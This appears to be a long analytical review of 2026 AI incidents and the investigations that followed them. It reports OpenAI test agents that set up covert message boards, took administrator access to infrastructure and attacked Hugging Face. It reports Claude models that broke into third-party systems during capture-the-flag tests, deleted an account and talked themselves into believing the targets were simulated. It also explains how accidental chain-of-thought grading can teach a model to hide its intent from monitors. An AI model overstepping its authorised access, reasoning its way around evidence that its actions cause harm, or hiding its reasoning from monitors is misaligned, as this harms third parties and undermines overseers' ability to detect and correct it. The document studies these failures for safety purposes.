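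They also left the difficult tasks unchanged. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agent that wrote the first note in May also could not do its task, because a file was missing. So after the restart, the agents had the same reason as before to look for help, and a shared server where they could look for it. According to METR, the server software does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another before they began exchanging messages on purpose.

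The persistent model was also unchanged. Engineers can rebuild a server from a clean copy, but OpenAI had no obviously clean copy of this model to restore, because the message board was already open when its training began. OpenAI later searched the stored reasoning from training and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, sometimes earning a reward for it. In rare cases, agents had also learned to use improvised channels to work together. The company thinks this probably made it easier for agents to come up with the idea of a message board during the July tests.

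That explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not settle it. Perhaps any persistent model would have found the same solution if OpenAI had given it an impossible task and a server full of other agents' traces. METR's account gives this some support, because the agent that started the main July board first examined the server for other reasons and thought of leaving messages there only hours later. It did not know that agents had set up a smaller board earlier that day. Researchers could test the two explanations by training a similar model without the message board and giving it the same test. METR could not question the original model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

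Under either explanation, OpenAI needed to do more than repair the server before restarting the tests. Repairing it would not remove a habit the model had learned in training. If the situation instead produced the behaviour each time, only one security flaw in that situation had been removed.

### Why the warnings did not reach the people in charge

OpenAI had known about the message board, in some sense, for almost six weeks when responders were repairing the server on 5 and 6 July. But according to the technical report, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", and OpenAI is still reviewing why.

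The finding probably went unaddressed partly because nobody in particular was responsible for it. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who sees one agent leave a note for another may find it curious without thinking of it as a break-in. A security engineer who sees an agent scanning a network will think of a break-in until they learn that a hacking test is running. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue, but they could easily have treated it as a sufficient explanation for the agents' behaviour, since agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack something.

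The usual postmortem triggers would not have helped much. On 27 June no service was down, no data was known to be lost and the on-call staff had decided against intervening, so Google's list of triggers gave them no clear reason to open a postmortem. The late May sighting comes closer to meeting Google's monitoring-failure trigger, since people had apparently found something that no alarm had reported. But that trigger only works if the people who find the problem already think of it as an incident. Recognising the 4 July outage required no such judgement, because a server that does not respond is plainly broken.

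The outage may also have narrowed the investigation it started. Responders who ask how an intruder took over a server look for the flaw and fix it. They would have learned more by asking how so many separate agents had ended up on the same server, sharing the same tricks. Staff had a partial answer from 27 June onward, but it had not reached the people who decided when testing could resume.

OpenAI has described this lapse in two slightly different ways. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" with the benefit of hindsight, which suggests that the warnings were clear only afterwards. In its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is an admission that staff had enough information to act at the time. The summary's wording seems closer to the truth, at least for 27 June.

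### What OpenAI counted as impact

OpenAI writes in the introduction to the technical report, and again in the summary, that the activity had no impact on its "customer data, product functionality, or availability". Outage postmortems normally measure these things, and by those measures OpenAI had no incident in May, June or July.

These measures leave out most of the harm the incident did to OpenAI itself, though the report also describes the damage to Hugging Face in detail and discusses what went wrong in training. Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company shut down the persistent model and the models derived from it, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of its next model,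 Astra.

An outside rule might not have caught the problem either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the possibility that Europe's incident-reporting rules do not cover the persistent model, which OpenAI used only internally. Counting the effects on customers is a poor way to measure the danger of a model they never use. A more informative count would include how many models trained while the message board was open and how often training rewarded agents for going out of bounds.

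### A rare coincidence, an alignment problem or a bad response?

OpenAI's description of the failure changed over five weeks. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and mentioned neither of the early warnings. By 26 August, the company was calling the agents' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot".

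The technical report is more reassuring than that phrase suggests. In it, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, a model that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. The company has some evidence that the circumstances mattered. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Some agents also refused to join the attack when they found out what the others were doing.

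But the first two conditions, unsolvable tasks and a persistent model, do not look rare. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI admits that in large training runs it is hard to ensure that every task is solvable. OpenAI also made the model persistent on purpose. The third condition followed from the first two, since agents started leaving messages when they could not finish their tasks, in both May and July.

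This is the best argument that there is a general alignment problem, in which training produces agents that will break rules to complete a task. Other evidence also supports this view. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left behind. Researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

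It is unclear how general the problem is. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, and the hundredfold reduction suggests that the same models are much less likely to do this in ordinary products. If so, the models still have the disposition, but it depends heavily on conditions. Those conditions will recur, because OpenAI has to test its models without safeguards to learn what they are capable of.

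METR also disagrees with OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but METR found that many could already produce the required answer. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

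Security practitioners tend to see a more familiar kind of failure. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package server but failed to add monitoring that would have caught them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". According to Tom's Hardware, Williams had earlier described the escape as a failure of controls because a model with these abilities was not properly contained. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

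Williams has the better explanation of why Hugging Face was harmed. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and not resumed it until the company understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism and lists weak escalation among the causes in its summary.

A better response would not have changed the model, though. By 27 June, it had already been in training for 16 days with access to the message board. Closer monitoring after the rebuild might have caught the agents on 8 July, but they would still have tried. As part of its planned repairs, OpenAI is isolating its research systems more strictly and changing its training so that models stop or ask for help when a task is broken. The isolation is easier to check than the training change, because engineers can test it by attacking their own network.

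## Why did Anthropic change its diagnosis from an operational failure to a misaligned model?

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it blamed this mainly on a mistake in the test setup. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had also been misaligned.

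Anthropic already had the transcripts of those three incidents in July, but it had no test of whether the models' own explanations for their actions were true.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

No alarm at Anthropic led to any of these discoveries. On Thursday 23 July, the company began a retrospective scan, a search of stored transcripts for failures missed at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the scan covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the scan began and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

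The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months. The latest was days old. On 18 July, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, checked the registry's logs and found that PyPI itself had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. But PyPI presumably could not tell that the package came from a test at Anthropic.

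Anthropic had spent the spring improving its monitoring of the agents its staff use. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this work left out evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The July scan also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had used an AI agent to find the relevant ones, but the agent overlooked this batch. Staff found it in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

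Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test of the search, and the first stage could catch only failures that left signs of internet access. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties.

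### What the models did

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an outside company, Irregular, built the environments for all four incidents. Each incident occurred during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

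- Claude Mythos 5 published its package in the hope that the fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter that company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in at least one of them it deleted a user's account.
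- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it later broke into a third party's system.

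### The July diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The prompt had given the models false information, so they assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic thought this assumption was arguably reasonable.

A blameless review treats an engineer in much the same way. Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" only to explain that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, whatever its partner's share, but its account of Claude followed the same pattern. This approach is hard to apply to Claude because Claude was both the operator and the product that might be faulty, and the main evidence of what it had believed was its own chain of thought.

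Some of the July evidence already suggested misalignment. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it correctly gave the year as 2026. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

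The LessWrong forum post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that the field needs "better thinking around model beliefs when models engage in motivated reasoning". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious about a similar incident in its own tests, writing in August that the evidence so far was mixed and that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

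By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues, but it still listed as unanswered whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic fully revised its diagnosis on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company calls the two issues biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

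### Could Mythos 5 recognise the real internet?

If a false belief caused the attacks, a model that recognised the truth should have stopped. Anthropic tested this most thoroughly on Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried the company most.

Investigators first checked whether the model could recognize that it was acting on a real system. They showed each tool reply that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh instance of the same model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the reply was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. Anthropic reports that the fresh instances judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way for only three of its actions, or about 1%. It described what it saw as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and did not address the question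 for the remaining 27%.

So Mythos 5 had the ability, but the gap alone does not prove bias. The original instance had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to discount signs of a real network, and nobody was asking it at every step whether its environment was real.

The second of these objections does not apply to the internal research model, because it had spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from that stretch as a sign that the system was real, while fresh instances interpreted 66% that way. When investigators replayed the stretch, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original error was not a fluke.

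### Did its answers follow the evidence?

Investigators also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th. Yet evidence that it was on the real internet had been mounting throughout, so an honestly mistaken model should have become less sure that it was in a simulation.

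When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. It also acknowledged harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27% versus 13%).

Anthropic warns that the wording of a question changed the answers considerably, and it describes the effect of privacy as modest. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. However, the answers do show that the model's stated confidence depended on more than the evidence.

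### Did changing the evidence change the behaviour?

Investigators tested the July explanation more directly by resampling. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited the tool output, and reran the model many times from there. When they added signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

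If the false belief had been driving the attack, the attack should have become less common when the model's statements about its target changed so much. Part of the July explanation still holds, though. When investigators inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model's view of its situation therefore affected its behavior, but it was reckless because it had to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop.

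Anthropic also found what it calls a momentum effect. Investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A few steps of the model's own work were often enough to override a direct instruction. Anthropic suspects that the same momentum affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

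These experiments have weaknesses. Another Claude model invented the replies to the resampled actions, and AI graders classified most of the results. The reruns also began partway through a transcript that already contained bad behaviour, which the model may have just continued. These problems affect comparisons between conditions less than they affect the absolute rates, and the case against the July diagnosis depends mainly on those comparisons.

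### The other models failed differently

Opus 4.7 had no false belief about reality to correct. When asked during the attack, it said its target was a real company 89% of the time and said it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It acted against the target in about two thirds of reruns, whether or not they included a record showing that the target was a long-established business. A banner forbidding access cut that share to 23%, and in almost all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

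Opus 4.7 had assumed that it had permission, and the question of ownership or authorisation came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. When investigators asked exactly who had authorised it to attack a real company's systems, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

In July, Anthropic had cautiously wondered whether more advanced models were responding better, because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped of its own accord. But that was a single transcript, and a lucky one. When investigators reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If that rate held and each stretch of ten actions were independent of the last, the model would need about 130 actions before it was more likely than not to have stopped. If the stretches were not independent, it might have gone on indefinitely.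 Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Other results for this model support the operational diagnosis. The exercise had given the model no way to end a broken task without penalty. When investigators gave it a command for doing so, it used the command every time, within four turns of losing its target.

| Model | How it regarded the real target | What stopped it in reruns | What mostly did not |
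|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | As simulated, after brief doubts | A flat statement that the host was real, or a very recent reminder of scope | Strong signs of a real system |
| Internal research model | As part of a replica of the internet | A way to abandon the task, or a sentence placed in its reasoning that the target was real | The name of a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | As real but part of the exercise | Notice that access was forbidden | More evidence that the company was real |
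| Early Opus 4.6 | As part of the exercise | Not tested | Not tested |

Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less closely. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and only 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party. The company is less concerned about this case because the model kept trying to quit.

### Interpretability added little

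Investigators also used interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal activity, including one that turns this activity into a written description. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the description contained a sign that the surroundings were real. With a second tool, investigators found activity associated with words such as "probably" slightly more often in sentences about the simulation than in comparable text (11.6% against 8.2%).

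These hints are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down. But the first tool can produce false descriptions, and some of its output has an innocent explanation. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and no experiment settled what Mythos 5 actually believed. The revised diagnosis does not depend on the answer. Resampling made the question less important because it showed which changes in the situation altered the model's actions and which did not.

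### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. It did find milder forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. A classifier flagged these in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% later. Since the rate did not rise, training probably did not reward the habit directly.

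In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks where a flaw sometimes made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that its surroundings in training were simulated. Anthropic suggests that a model with this history may lean towards the same conclusion whenever it is unsure.

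A more concrete lead was Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained with early versions of exercises that make a task impossible and reward the model for accepting that it can't be done. The second was trained without them and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. OpenAI made a similar choice with the sycophantic GPT-4o, when users' approval also outweighed a weak warning sign.

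A later experiment suggests that the exercises work. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained a new version with more of the exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the median score fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. That does not explain the incident, however. Several older Claude models did worse than Mythos 5 on the same kind of test, and Anthropic does not know why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

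### Would containment have been enough?

Many security practitioners saw the incidents as a failure of containment. McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called them "the same containment story, with more evidence" after the Hugging Face attack. McKerchar believed that the controls that stop a human attacker will also stop an AI agent. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reported a similar view from other security experts.

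Both articles appeared within about a day of the July disclosure, but the September evidence does not undermine their practical advice. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it calls the configuration error their "proximate cause". McKerchar accepts that a model's own restraint can add another layer of defence.

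Containment is less satisfactory as an explanation of what the models did. Nobody had misconfigured anything in AISI's tests; according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

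In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) reran this case in simulation. They edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person, but it continued in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 samples.

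Turning off internet access would have prevented the harm, and AISI no longer leaves it on as standard, but the open connection does not explain why the model attempted the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also put several models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. When GPT-5.6 Sol held back, it was mainly because it judged the attack harmful or out of scope. Since the scenarios were the same, the difference must come largely from the models. The lower rate does not mean GPT-5.6 Sol is safe, because agents running a version of that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

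The two diagnoses are therefore compatible. The open connection made the harm possible, and the models' dispositions led them to use it. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, these are holes in two layers of defence, and closing either would probably have prevented most of the damage. AISI (2026) similarly concludes from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that the model's behaviour also needs investigating.

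Each repair protects against different future accidents. Isolation protects tests that can run without the internet, but many of the agents customers use need internet access. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and expects the safeguards on its released models to help. That is plausible, but one of its own monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning about a simulation.

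If Anthropic had closed its review in July, it would have secured its test environments, monitored them more closely and checked its suppliers more carefully. It had also promised some further training, but it would have had much less reason to re-examine the exercises it had left out of Mythos 5. If Irregular's environments had been properly sealed from the start, there would have been no incident to review, but Mythos 5 would still have had the same disposition, which Anthropic's pre-release tests had failed to reveal.

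## How is a failure reviewed when no harm has been observed?

Anthropic learned how reckless Mythos 5 could be because the model had broken into other organisations' systems. Accidental chain-of-thought grading, a training error that affected Mythos Preview, leaves no comparable evidence.

Anthropic disclosed errors of this kind in February and April 2026, and OpenAI did so in May. Neither company could start from a broken service or an injured customer, so both had to run experiments to find out whether the errors had done any damage.

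### How grading the reasoning can spoil it

In 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor that could read an agent's reasoning was very good at detecting when the agent tried to cheat on programming tasks. But penalising the model whenever it reasons about cheating can backfire.

Suppose a model cheats in two attempts at a task, but writes in its reasoning that it will fake the result in only one of them. A grader that sees only the finished work gives both attempts the same score. A grader that also reads the reasoning may give a lower score to the attempt that mentions faking, and training then makes the other attempt more likely. The model still cheats, but its reasoning no longer shows it. thezvi's blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning that training directly on the reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent" and does not eliminate all misbehaviour.

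This can happen unintentionally if the grader receives the reasoning along with the answer and gives a score that depends on the reasoning. Many graders would ignore the reasoning. For example, a program that checks a spreadsheet's total will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. The Mythos Preview error may have had little effect, because success is often easy to check in the kinds of task it affected. But Anthropic concedes that in some cases preference models, which are trained to score answers the way people would, received the reasoning. A preference model could easily give a higher score to reasoning that never mentions a shortcut.

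The damage is probably limited. Redwood Research expects this sort of training to change mainly what a model tends to write down, and not to make it much better at solving hard problems without writing. A model would then still have to plan anything complicated in the text, though it could more easily leave out a passing thought about wanting to cheat.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that a technical error had let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject connected with misuse. Although few episodes were affected, a grader is probably more likely to object to a model's reasoning about misuse than to its reasoning about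 routine subjects.

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model, published a few days later, Anthropic wrote that it does not directly reward models during training for making their reasoning look a particular way. It used this statement to support its argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers.

In April, Anthropic disclosed the second error, which exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes and had also affected Opus 4.6. The February statement about Opus 4.6 had therefore been wrong. When Anthropic repeated the statement in April, it added the word "generally". Anthropic later reported that the error had also affected 7.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's episodes.

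The February test results contained a possible symptom. In the secret side task test, Opus 4.5's reasoning mentioned the side task 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suggested that its recent models did not reliably mention such tasks because they had learned early in training from older models' reasoning, and because they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers, where graders are supposed to see it.

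Both reasons also apply to Opus 4.5, so they do not readily explain the drop. The second error is a more likely cause, since Anthropic lists Opus 4.6, but not Opus 4.5, among the affected models. But many other things changed between the two models, and only a comparison of the same model trained with and without the error could show whether the error was responsible.

The results for Mythos Preview were mixed. Its rate of undetected success rose on the same test, but on a second test of this kind it did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through long conversations. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase to check whether the original wording carried hidden information, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well.

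Based on this evidence, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that its monitoring would be reliable in most situations. But most of these tests measure how well a model hides something when told to, and the paraphrase test looks for hidden codes. None would show that a model had stopped mentioning something without being told to, which is the most likely effect of accidental grading.

### OpenAI's scan of old training runs

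When Redwood criticised Anthropic over these errors, it praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found a limited amount of accidental grading that had affected released models. Its co-founder Greg Brockman (2026) shared the announcement and called the work "extremely interesting".

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects grading of a model's chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL), and ran it over earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the findings. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes, although Redwood could not tell whether this was a share of all the model's RL or only of one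 part.

Unlike Anthropic's search for hacking incidents, this retrospective scan examined what the graders had received rather than what the models had done, so it could find the error even if no model had ever behaved oddly. Good records can show whether a grader saw the reasoning, but the effect on the model is much harder to establish.

### How OpenAI tested for damage

OpenAI first checked whether access to the reasoning had changed the grader's scores by comparing a grader that received the reasoning with one that did not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions, so any effect was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording a prompt.

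The company also measured the models' monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had proposed three kinds of test for this:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
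- A process test checks whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer.
- An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can tell that the finished work has some property, for example that the model cheated.

The score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for computing the score and most of the test data, so other researchers can use the same measure.

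The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments to learn how much grading of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the features it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments graded the reasoning in more episodes than the accident had for any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

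### What the tests could have missed

Redwood mostly agrees. Learning only that the accident had happened would have made it more worried about the risk of deploying these models, and it says OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of that extra worry. The tests rule out a large effect, which was reasonable to fear beforehand.

A small effect could still matter because training repeats it over an enormous number of episodes. Redwood points out that two blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could not rule out a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood gives the example of a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, with the grader marking it down only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals without otherwise changing its reasoning. The grader comparison would look normal,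 and the monitorability score would not change.

In this scenario, the pressure applies to 0.1% of 1.5% of episodes, or 1.5 in every 100,000. Redwood's review gives the figure as 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right if the model mentioned such goals in 1% of the affected episodes. Redwood argues that even this fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the training in almost all the published research on how quickly monitorability decays. The corrected figure makes that amount of training ten times smaller, but the argument could still be right. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

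OpenAI's own experiments partly answer this worry, since they also used a lot of training. But a model may learn to drop a rare remark about its goals much faster, or much more slowly, than it learns to sound confident. Redwood suggested repeating the experiments with features closer to the ones that matter. It also asked for the average difference between the two graders' scores, as a fraction of the normal spread of rewards. This would serve the same purpose as Kaplan's rule of reporting the smallest change a test could have detected. Without such a figure, readers can't tell how much damage OpenAI could have missed when it found no clear damage.

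Redwood thinks it is plausible but unlikely that the accident taught these models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things. It puts the chance at perhaps 3%, which is one reviewer's judgement, not a measurement. Even if the models did learn this, Redwood expects a monitor to catch most harmful actions about as well as before, because the model would still have to reason about what it was doing. The bigger problem would be losing evidence about the model's goals. Developers would see fewer warning signs in training and might pass the same habit on to later models.

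How reassuring this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. For example, OpenAI staff told Redwood that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood finds the case very reasonable if the missing details favour OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if the reader ignores every claim made without evidence. Redwood calls it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people. The review did improve the disclosure, because OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft and then added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

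### What to do about models already in use

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed these errors, people were already using the affected models, and Anthropic's own staff relied heavily on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview for coding and research. Withdrawing the models would certainly have disrupted users, and the benefit was uncertain.

Rolling back might not have helped either, because models can pick up habits from text written by earlier models, as happened with the goblins. Mythos Preview learned partly from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. According to Anthropic, this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

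Redwood adds that rewards for a model's answers can spill over into how it reasons, even when no grader sees the reasoning. It thinks inheritance and spillover could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It also thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and guesses that this is mainly for reasons other than accidental grading. If Redwood is right, a developer that never accidentally graded its models' reasoning would still have to test whether that reasoning was informative.

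A developer can, however, rely less on the evidence that the error may have spoiled. If its case for releasing a model depends on reading the model's reasoning, it can lower its confidence, add other kinds of monitoring or restrict what the model may do. In a somewhat similar situation, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. That is a sensible way to treat a lapse in a safeguard, because the risk was higher during those months whether or not anyone took advantage of the gap.

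### Do the repeated errors show inadequate processes?

Redwood's complaint about repeated errors at Anthropic covers the two in Opus 4.6 and one in the older Claude Opus 4. Graders had also seen the older model's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that after noticing the first error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process so that it could not happen again.

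The larger error would have been easy to find by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received, as Redwood suggests. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that a sample of 100 would contain none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would need to know that the graders should not see reasoning, and the check would work best once a full training run had provided a representative sample. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of including the smaller error. For rare cases, Redwood proposes an automated test that alters only the reasoning in a stored episode and checks whether the reward changes.

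Redwood, an outsider, guesses that somebody could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken one person a couple of weeks. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood attributes the error to many teams building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for making sure that none of the tasks exposed the reasoning.

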